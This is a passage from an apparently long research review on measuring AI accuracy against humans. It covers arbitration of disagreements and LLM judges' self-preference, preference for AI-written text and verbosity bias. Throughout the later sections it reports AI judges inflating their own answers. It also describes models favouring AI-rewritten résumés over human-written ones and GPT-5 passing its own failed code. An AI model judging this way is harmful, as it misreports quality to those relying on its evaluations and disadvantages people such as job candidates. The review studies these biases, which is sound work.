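If the AI and the human are not equally accurate, settling their disagreements with a coin flip hides the difference. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90% of cases and the human on 85%. A coin flip gives both a score of 89%, while a perfect arbiter gives 91.5% and 86.5%, which preserves the true gap of five points. The FDA warns that a perfect arbiter can show which of two tests is right more often but not by how much. That warning applies to sensitivity and specificity, which depend on how many of the unchecked cases are truly positive. It does not apply to the gap in overall accuracy,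 because the agreed cases add the same amount to both scores.

Even with a perfect arbiter, shared errors inflate measured accuracy. If the human and the AI kept the same accuracies but were both wrong in 50 cases instead of 10, they would disagree in only 100 cases. Each would score 950, so the evaluator would report half the true error rate for both.

### Human errors that disagreements expose

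The disagreements can still be informative. When laboratories tried software that reads culture plates for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, supervisors re-examined the images on which the software and the human technologist differed. According to *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* (2016), some of those plates had colonies that the technologist had missed.

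Expert answer keys contain such errors too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from specialists. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and each corrected solution matched the agent's. The agent's final score was 49 out of 50.

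This is good evidence that the specialists had been wrong on those problems, because they corrected their own work on calculations they could check step by step, and no language model made the final decision. It is weaker evidence of how often specialists err, or of whether 49 is exactly the right score, because the paper's main text describes no similar re-examination of answers that matched the key from the start. An automated analysis did find two prompts that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the grading key allows for the different readings.

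Leaving agreed answers unchecked matters more when two parties can easily arrive at the same wrong answer. On yes/no questions, any two mistakes on the same case match. The physics answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so the specialist and the agent would almost never make the same mistake independently. To agree on a wrong answer, they would need a shared source of error, such as a faulty formula in a published paper that both relied on. The distortion is therefore probably small here, though each such case would take two points off the score.

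One-sided checking had more effect in a larger audit. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined six physics benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four of the benchmarks and had physicists review the 250 answers the grader rejected, but not the 252 it accepted. The physicists blamed the question or answer key in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 12. They had seen the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, so they did not judge independently of AI.

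On the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the grader had accepted the model's answers to 104 of 202 questions. The audit then removed 86 flawed questions, all from the rejected ones. This raises the pass rate in that run from 51% to 90% without re-marking any answers. Some of the accepted questions may have been just as flawed, but they stayed in. But Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly despite a wrong answer key.

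Their work on a fifth benchmark, of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, is more convincing. Physicists reviewed every question, regardless of the model's answer, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found flaws in 30 questions and repaired all but one, which they dropped. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. So the benchmarks had understated what the model could do, though the one-sided audits don't show precisely by how much.

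### Choosing cases by model disagreement

Dataset builders are also tempted to check only the disagreements, since these easily show where the human labels may be wrong. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to clean up labels at the language-learning company Duolingo. The labels record what a short text reveals about its speaker, for example that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The collection had about 195,000 texts, far too many to label again.

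The researchers compared a language model's labels with the existing ones and sampled about two disagreements for every agreement for re-annotation. Including agreements distinguishes this method from discrepant analysis, because the re-annotators could find mistakes that the model and the first annotators had both made. The re-annotators made their own judgments before seeing any model output. A senior expert then audited random cases as well as selected disagreements, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

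Judged against the new labels, the original annotators rarely applied a label wrongly, but for most attributes they missed a large share of the texts that should have had the label, often around half. The sample was deliberately filled with disagreements, so the omission rate in the whole collection could be much lower. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the set as a challenging benchmark, not an unbiased sample.

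One of their side results shows how the circularity can return. On the re-annotated test set, four models scored between 39% and 44% at recognising that a speaker is a child, on a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels. When the researchers added back the texts nobody had re-annotated, with their old labels, scores rose above 70%. The added texts were easier partly because the researchers had sampled disagreements for re-annotation at a higher rate than agreements.

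### Checking some of the agreements

The most direct remedy is to verify a random sample of agreed cases and scale up the result. In the example with two 90% readers, an evaluator could check 200 of the 820 agreed cases against a reference standard. About 1.2% of the sample would be wrong, which implies about 10 errors among all 820 and lowers both scores from 91% to 90%. The margin of error would be roughly 1.2 points.

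Hawkins and colleagues give formulas for the estimates and their margins that do not require errors to be independent. In their 3,000-sample example, 200 checks in each of the four groups gave the same precision as about 1,450 checks on samples drawn without regard to the first two results. The FDA suggests a similar design, checking every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, but warns that the necessary sample may still be large.

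Sending the agreed cases to the same arbiter that settles the contested ones is cheaper, but it works less well as a correction. Suppose the arbiter is right 95% of the time on agreed cases, whether or not the agreed answer is correct. It would overturn nearly all of the 10 shared errors, but also about 40 of the 810 correct answers, so four out of five of its changes would be mistakes. If it tended to make the same errors as the AI, it would also miss many of the 10. This check is more useful as a test of the arbiter. If the arbiter overturns 6% of answers that are almost all correct, an evaluator has good reason to doubt its verdicts on the contested cases.

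Alonzo and Pepe propose a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule that leaves out the test under evaluation. Their chlamydia figure of 82.8% used a rule that counts a sample as infected if either culture or PCR is positive. They also show how to run the resolver test, here PCR, on only a sample of the culture-negative cases, weighting each result by the inverse of the sampling fraction. The choice of rule matters because "either is positive" catches more true cases but also counts both tests' false positives as infections.

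When both the human and the AI are being evaluated, the reference standard has to exclude the judgements of both. If a case counted as positive whenever the human called it positive or a biopsy was positive, the human could never raise a false alarm and would have a specificity of 100% by definition. A standard that included the judgements of a model closely related to the AI would similarly favour the AI, though to a lesser degree.

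**Latent class models** need no reference standard. They treat the truth about each case as hidden and find the accuracies that best explain how often several readers agree. Three readers can give eight patterns of yes/no answers. The frequencies of those patterns provide seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for the share of positive cases and each reader's sensitivity and specificity.

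The simplest of these models assume conditional independence, meaning that the readers err independently once the truth about a case is fixed. With a language model as the third reader, this is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the human, the AI and the arbiter are each right on 90% of cases, half the cases are positive, and all three do equally well on positive and negative ones. Let x be the rate at which the human and the AI agree, y the rate for the human and the arbiter, and z the rate for the AI and the arbiter. The model's estimate of the human's accuracy, H, then satisfies:

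(2H − 1)² = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) / (2z − 1)

If all errors are independent, each pair agrees on 82% of cases and the estimate of the human's accuracy is correct, at 90%. If the errors of the AI and the arbiter instead correlate at 0.56, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among frontier judges, those two agree on 92% of cases and nothing else changes. Their extra agreement raises the accuracy estimates for both to 96% and lowers the human's to 85%, even though no arbiter has issued a biased verdict.

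More elaborate models allow for correlated errors. But Subtil and colleagues cite work by Albert and Dodd showing that models with different assumptions about the correlation can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates. Choosing between them requires outside evidence about the truth, including in cases where the readers agree.

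## Experiments in which models judge their own and other models' answers

A language model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. In a recent medical experiment, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, and the seven other judges also gave its answers the best average rank. A model's win rate when it judges itself depends both on how good its answers are and on how generously it judges them. To measure self-preference, researchers have to control for answer quality.

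### Taking quality out of the comparison

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimate quality with a panel of three other models, whose majority verdicts they call gold judgments. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's. Let δ be the true difference in quality and b the judge's bias toward its own answer. The judge then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference between the two, averaged over all questions:

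DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Self-preference is measured here as the win rate that the judge gives itself minus the win rate that the panel gives it. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged the same pairs of answers, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the panel gave Qwen 54.5%. By this measure, Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama favoured itself. Without the panel's figure, the results would have suggested that Qwen slightly favoured itself.

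The measure is only as accurate as the panel. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel and the people picked the same winner 74% of the time. They gave the stronger model similar overall win rates, 66% and 63%, because many of their disagreements cancelled out, but the 3-point gap is still larger than the bias that Chen and colleagues report for several large models. If language models share a taste, a panel of them will also count it as quality.

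Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores instead. Three trained annotators scored each of 5,364 answers, which nine models had written to 596 prompts, and the same nine models then scored them too. A regression splits each judge's score into parts:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if a relative of the judge wrote it)

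Here a measures how lenient the judge is, β how closely it follows the human scores, γ how much it favors its own answers, and λ how much it favors answers from other models in its family. A further term adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness or conciseness. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and a = 0, a judge would give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to one from a model outside its family, even if people had rated both at 0.5.

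The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families. These effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, but the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about that much.

With this method, γ also includes the effect of anything that judges and people value differently, if it is more common in the judge's own answers. A judge that scores tables higher than people do, and uses them often, will appear to favor its own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this for length, which made almost no difference, but nobody can check every feature of style. Errors in the human scores also leave some real quality unaccounted for, and γ can include that too.

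A simpler approach is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. If Qwen rates an answer by Qwen more highly than other judges rate that same answer, the quality of the answer can't explain the difference. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show algebraically why this works. Their judges came from four model families and compared answers from all four, though no judge saw an answer it had written itself. A judge's average support for a family's answers is

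support = 0.5 + q + e

where q reflects how good that family's answers are and e is the extra support that this judge gives them. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three gives 4/3 × (q + e), so strong families look biased. Comparing its support for its own family with the other three judges' support for the same family gives 4/3 × e, and q drops out.

In the first calculation, Qwen appears heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi, a weaker family, appears unbiased. In the second, which uses the same data, the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, against 54.4% for the other judges, and the Yi judge supported Yi's 49.7% of the time, against 42.1%. Both favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Gemma favoured its own by 8.4 points and Llama by 3.4. On a subset of comparisons that people had also judged, adding the human verdicts to the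 analysis did not shrink the effect.

At least one careful comparison found no detectable self-preference in any of the three model families it covered. The test, reported in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), subtracts both human ratings and the ratings of judges from outside the family being tested.

### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest fixed-answer experiment in medicine. It used 620 questions across 30 specialties, which practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform while caring for patients. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question in the role of the relevant specialist. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, which were shown without names and in random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy,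 clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst by overall clinical judgment. The experiment and its follow-ups produced 13,760 judgments.

Their main measure, for each answer, is:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Since 1 is the best rank, a positive number means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), out of a maximum of seven in a list of eight. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and correcting for the order in which the answers appeared made no difference.

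The ranks in this table follow from the paper's overall averages:

| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
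| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

Each answer was ranked against seven rivals, so the ranks also give head-to-head results. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred its own answer to a rival's in 89.5% of comparisons, while the other judges preferred Sol's answer in about 48%.

The biases are not quite comparable between models, because the best models can't rank themselves much higher than the other judges do. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 second on average, so its bias could not exceed about one place, and it came close to that limit. The Qwen models could have ranked themselves much higher than the other judges did, but they ranked themselves only slightly higher.

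Scores and ranks gave different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. A strict judge can give its own answer a low score and the other answers even lower ones, and only the ranking matters when choosing between two answers.

Ansari and colleagues tested several explanations for the bias. To check whether the five criteria happened to reward each model's own habits, they had judges rank answers to a random 100 questions on overall quality alone. The bias was still +1.26. They also told judges who had written each answer on 200 questions, which should have increased the bias if judges had been guessing the authors and favouring their own answers. It fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. The bias did not clearly vary by medical specialty.

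Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after controlling for which model wrote it. But all judges see the same answers, so length can produce self-preference only if a model reacts to the length of its own answers differently from the other judges. On the physicians' questions, a model's bias toward its own answer was 0.54 places smaller when that answer was twice the model's usual length.

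The team also had the models conduct 200 simulated consultations with a patient played by a ninth model. The bias was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Longer-than-usual conversations went with more self-preference, not less, so length doesn't consistently explain the bias. The consultations also show that a raw win rate, the share of rivals a model places below itself, is a misleading measure of bias. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best average rank of the eight models after two turns and the worst after eight, so its win rate appropriately fell from 73% to 30%. But at every length, it ranked its own conversation higher than the other judges did.

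The physicians' blinded review is incomplete, so these results show that models disagree with other models about their own answers, but not which side is right. If Claude Opus 5 did write the best answer almost every time, it was right to rank its own answer first almost every time, and its bias of +0.97 measures the other judges' mistakes. It is much harder to defend all eight models this way. They cannot all have written the best answer, and each of the two Qwen models would have to be a better judge of its own weak answers than the seven other models, most of which wrote stronger ones.

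### Recognition and familiarity

Early explanations of self-preference focused on whether models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries. They had no human ratings of quality. Their evidence for bias was that when two models judged the same pairs, the models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so they could not both be right.

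When asked which summary it had written, GPT-4 chose correctly 73.5% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and both exceeded 90% accuracy with 500 training examples. Among the trained models, those that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. This correlation suggests that models prefer their summaries because they recognise them but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not prove it.

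Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiarity was enough. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a model finds a text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word). For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is:

exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

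If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own output usually has low perplexity because the model chose tokens to which it gave a high probability. Based on figures from Awuni and colleagues, typical perplexity was about 2 for answers from a judge's own model family and about 4 for answers from other families.

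Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of chatbot answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the models' choices with those of human voters. Most models favoured the lower-perplexity answer, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. Among pairs with a similar difference in perplexity, most models' choices depended little on whether they had written one of the answers. This suggests that they prefer familiar text even when they didn't write it.

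They also measured bias the same way as arbiter bias, with human votes in place of the truth. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer, so its bias was 0.52. These rates are close to those of the biased arbiter in the worked example, but people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or about 7 to 1. At those odds, the earlier bell-curve model gives a best bias of about 0.73 for a judge as discerning as GPT-4, so GPT-4 may not have favored its own answers too much against these opponents.

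GPT-4 showed the largest bias, but it was also one of the two models whose perplexity the researchers couldn't measure, so they couldn't test their explanation on it.

Later work supports part of the familiarity account. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for the probability each judge assigned to each answer, the same-family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They treat this result as descriptive, not as proof of a cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports only a modest correlation, of about −0.3 to −0.4, between perplexity and preference when one answer is in English and the other in another language. The judge's preference for English persisted even when the perplexity difference was the same. Rewriting both answers in a uniform style reduces the bias but does not remove it. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 points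 to 7.2.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without any differences in writing style. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and then all ten scored the selections without knowing who had made them. The selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. But the models' overall preference for their own selections vanished (+0.003 on a seven-point scale) once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on just two adjacent scores. Choosing story elements is very different from diagnosing patients, but the result suggests that blind self-preference depends heavily on wording. Together with the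 small drop when Ansari and colleagues named the authors, it also makes deliberate favouritism an unlikely explanation.

### Voting for a rival's wrong answer

The most serious criticism of this research is that much of what looks like self-preference is guesswork. Many studies count how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is worse. But those are questions the judge has already got wrong, so it may not know enough to tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, kept the better answer as the opponent, and had the judge choose again:

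excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

If the judge is only guessing, both probabilities are about the same and the excess is zero.

They applied this control to 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier experimental designs, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and on average about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. With the control, GPT-4 chose other models' inferior news summaries more often than its own, reversing the earlier finding, although this result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior.

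The control also overturns a conclusion about model size. Chen and colleagues had found that larger models were less biased, with a DBG score of 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. These are the results for the same family on the same set of open-ended questions, against the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B:

| Qwen2.5 judge (billions of parameters) | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
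|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 35.8% | +3.3 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model effectively chose between answers at random. Random choice gives a weak model half the wins when its answers deserve very few, which produces a large DBG score without any bias. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes were specific to their own answers. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.3-70B picked its own wrong answer 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it picked another model's wrong answer.

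This criticism only partly applies to the fixed-answer rankings. Guessing can inflate a comparison between judges, as the smallest Qwen model's DBG score shows, but only for a model whose answers the other judges place in the lower half. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5. In the medical experiment, random ranking would have given GPT-5.6 Sol a bias of about +0.2, but its actual bias was +2.94. Guessing would have pushed the answers of GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 down their own lists. It could account for the whole effect only for the two Qwen models, which the other judges ranked near the bottom.

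The judges in the re-analysis were also mostly small or old. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer ones on requirements that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a given test. On a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failed outputs 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1. GPT-5's ratio is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming requirements correctly, and the bugs it leaves in its own code are likely to be the ones it has trouble seeing, while weaker models leave obvious ones. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty, but this ratio doesn't match failures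 question by question.

However, a fixed-answer comparison cannot separate a preference for a certain style from a shared belief. A model that considers one drug the best choice will recommend it, and will then rank its own answer highly for recommending that drug. It might rank any other answer recommending the drug just as highly. Ansari and colleagues did not test for this, which would require a control like Roytburg and colleagues' for the medical questions, using another model's answer that gives the same advice in different words.

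Guessing is still a problem for arbitration. When the arbiter is the same model as the AI, the cases where the AI is right are mostly questions the model can answer, and the cases where the human is right are mostly questions it can't. If it guesses on the questions it can't answer, it picks the right answer in nearly all of the first group (s near 1) but only about half of the second (t near 0.5), which gives an arbiter bias of about 0.5.

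### No human among the candidates

Almost all the candidate answers in these experiments came from language models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every image-reading judge it tested, but this too was measured against other models' answers. These results may be weak evidence of how a judge would treat a radiologist's answer.

The fixed-answer method cannot detect a bias that all the judges share, because it only compares them with one another. If the medical experiment had included a physician's short, plainly worded answer alongside the eight existing ones, and every judge had ranked it last because of how it was written, no Answer Rank Bias in the table would have changed. Gold judgments from a panel of models have the same limitation. The human scores in *Play Favorites* could reveal a preference that models share, but only among answers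 written by models.

The exception is the study by Panickssery and colleagues, which also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly in those comparisons, but without human ratings of quality, we can't tell how much of this was bias and how much was because the models' summaries were better.

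## Experiments that set human answers against model answers

When a language model judges an AI's text against a person's, researchers can separate the model's bias from differences in quality by asking people to judge the same pairs without telling them who wrote which text. Few experiments have included both human-written texts and human judges, and their results depend heavily on the kind of text.

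### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a design from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive the same application under different names. A model read two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model, and chose between them. Both descriptions were of the same item, so there was no correct choice, and any consistent preference had to come from the text. A model that arbitrates between diagnoses should choose the better one regardless of how it is written.

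The judges included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, all several generations old by late 2026. The human texts were listings from shopping websites, abstracts of published papers and plot summaries from Wikipedia. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that experts typically write such listings and abstracts.

The 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues covers only products and papers. GPT-4 reduced each of 109 product listings to a set of facts, and a model wrote a new description from those facts. For each of 100 papers, a model received the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract. The researchers had to ask for roughly the original length, because otherwise the models wrote two to three times as much. Judges saw every pair in both orders.

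According to heise's *AI systems prefer their own texts*, GPT-4 chose the AI's product description 89% of the time in the published study, while people chose it 36% of the time. The models also chose AI text more often than people did for papers and films. The preprint's figures, which differ slightly, show how much the gap depends on the task. These percentages leave out people who had no preference:

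| Text | Written by | GPT-4 chose the AI's text | People chose the AI's text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | GPT-4 | 88% | 30% | 58 points |
| Product description | GPT-3.5 | 62% | 34% | 28 points |
| Paper abstract | GPT-4 | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| Paper abstract | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 53% | 7 points |

GPT-4 liked its own product descriptions and abstracts to a similar degree. But people disliked the product descriptions and liked the abstracts, so GPT-4's preference for the descriptions looks like a serious bias, while its preference for the abstracts may mostly reflect their quality. Laurito and colleagues similarly conclude that the product experiment shows discrimination against humans and that the abstract results are inconclusive.

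The human choices are the weakest part of the comparison. They came from a small group of research assistants, not from shoppers or specialists in the papers' fields, and the preprint describes them as preliminary.

Showing each pair in both orders prevents a tendency to choose the first item from creating a false preference for AI text, but that tendency can still hide a real preference. Some models strongly tended to choose whichever item came first, and in one set of product comparisons GPT-4 did so 75% of the time. Suppose a judge picks the first item regardless of content in 80% of comparisons, and picks the AI's text in 90% of the rest. Over both orders, it will choose the AI's text only 58% of the time.

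### Rewritten résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI was in wide use. Several models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, wrote their own versions of each résumé. The models then acted as recruiters and chose between versions of the same candidate's résumé.

After controlling for content quality, Xu and colleagues report that models favored their own versions over the human's, with bias scores of 67% to 82% and GPT-4o above 80%. The scores use a scale adapted from fairness research and are not win rates, so even a score well below 50% indicates a preference. The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the recruiter were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. The disadvantage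 was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

The models were much less consistent when both versions came from AI. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over Llama 3.3's by 69% and over GPT-4o's by 28%, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference for their own. GPT-4o therefore seems to favour AI writing in general more than its own. If the same is true of other models, choosing an arbiter from a different developer would not remove the preference for AI writing.

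Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to models recognising their own text. They reduced it by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore a résumé's source or by having it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. But self-recognition does not easily explain GPT-4o's results, because a model that favoured text it recognised as its own should also have favoured that text over Llama's.

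Human employers may share some of the models' preferences. Xu and colleagues cite Wiles and colleagues, who found that algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring. How much of the 67% to 82% is bias therefore depends on how well Xu and colleagues controlled for quality.

### Summaries that grow more alike

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, asked whether the preference for AI text fades as the AI text becomes more like the human text. They used 562 news and how-to articles with human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words, and asked models for summaries of about 100 words. Nine small models chose the better summary in each pair, and a choice counted only if the judge picked the same summary whichever came first. The researchers measured resemblance by averaging four standard scores for shared words and short phrases, where 0 means no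 overlap and 1 means identical text.

The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. When the two summaries shared few phrases, all but one of the nine judges tended to choose the AI summary. As overlap rose, the judges chose the AI summary less often and tied more often, meaning they chose the first summary both times or the last summary both times. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for example, chose the AI summary less than a quarter of the time once overlap passed 0.5.

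There were no human raters, so the AI summaries may have been better than the human ones. But the judges favoured even the summaries of a model with only 1 billion parameters, and it would be surprising if a model that small regularly wrote better summaries than people.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. Ordinary AI summaries never overlapped much with the human ones, so Fang and colleagues filled the upper end of the overlap scale by having models rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. Those rephrased versions shared both the human summary's wording and its choice of what to include.

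### Length, phrasing, layout and content

A judge might prefer AI text because it is longer, neatly laid out, or phrased in a familiar way, or because the judge agrees with its content. An experiment that changes several of these at once can't show which one mattered.

Length cannot fully explain the models' preference for AI text, because they preferred AI-written abstracts and news summaries that were about as long as the human versions. Length may still matter a great deal in experiments that don't control for it.

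*The Unreliable Judges*, by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), provides the most direct evidence of self-preference in language models that grade answers. It compared 71 human experts with six language models as graders of free-text answers. The models showed a strong self-preference, although neither they nor the experts could reliably tell which answers came from AI. The models' scores were related to an answer's length and range of vocabulary, but the experts' scores were not.

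Longer answers could score higher because they say more. To test this, the researchers shuffled the answers so that each appeared under a question it did not address. A grader judging content should then mark every answer down. The models marked down the short answers but still gave the long ones high scores.

They also intervened inside a model. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that tracks a property such as verbosity, then strengthen or weaken that pattern without changing the text. The team used this technique, called steering, and concluded that verbosity is a major cause of the bias. Steering can also disturb other properties, so the result from the shuffled answers is easier to interpret, but it is reassuring that the two results agree.

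Another way to isolate the effect of length is to pad an answer with filler. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred the padded versions. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was missing real content, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no verbosity bias in any of the judges it tested with a single pairwise rubric. Because the preference for length varies, it has to be checked for each judge and prompt.

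Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models with people directly. Six clinicians and five models scored answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, some written by clinicians and some by AI. The table shows how much the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was longer by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation:

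| Judge | Odds of a higher score for a longer answer |
|---|---|
| MedGemma | × 1.11 |
| Clinicians | × 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | × 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | × 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | × 2.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 3.38 |

The extra length would raise a 50% chance of a higher score to about 55% for the clinicians and GPT-5, and to 77% for Gemini.

Claude's figure looks inconsistent with its bias against padding in *Judging the Judges*. The versions of Claude may differ, but the tests also measure different things. Real answers are usually longer because they contain more advice, so a judge that rewards thoroughness will seem to reward length. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar, since the models penalized omissions more than irrelevant material. But the clinicians scored the same answers, and Claude and Gemini rewarded whatever the longer ones offered far more than the clinicians did.

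To isolate the effect of phrasing, researchers must change the words while keeping the facts the same. The résumé and product experiments nearly do this, but a rewrite can also change length and layout. The perplexity studies described earlier suggest that familiar wording has a separate effect. Layout is easier to isolate, at least in principle, because researchers can show judges the same sentences with and without headings and bullet points.

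For arbitration, the most important distinction is whether an arbiter prefers an answer for its style or its content. Suppose a radiologist and an AI reach different diagnoses. An experimenter could write up each diagnosis in both the radiologist's words and the AI's, then give an arbiter the different pairings. The cause is style if the verdict follows the wording, and content if the arbiter favors the same diagnosis however it is worded. Reformatting can't fix a preference based on content. The résumé experiment tested only the effect of style, because both versions described the same candidate.

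### Experts often prefer the AI's answer too

The obvious reply to these experiments, supported by good evidence, is that AI text is often better and that people who know the subject agree.

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) had 52 physicians rank three unlabelled answers to patients' questions from a Reddit forum. They ranked GPT-4's answer above a verified doctor's in 78% of comparisons. More than half of the physicians had practised for under five years, but the nine with more than 15 years' experience also ranked the verified doctors' answers last on average. However, the doctors' answers were unpaid forum replies, and even highly rated ones are not a doctor's most careful work.

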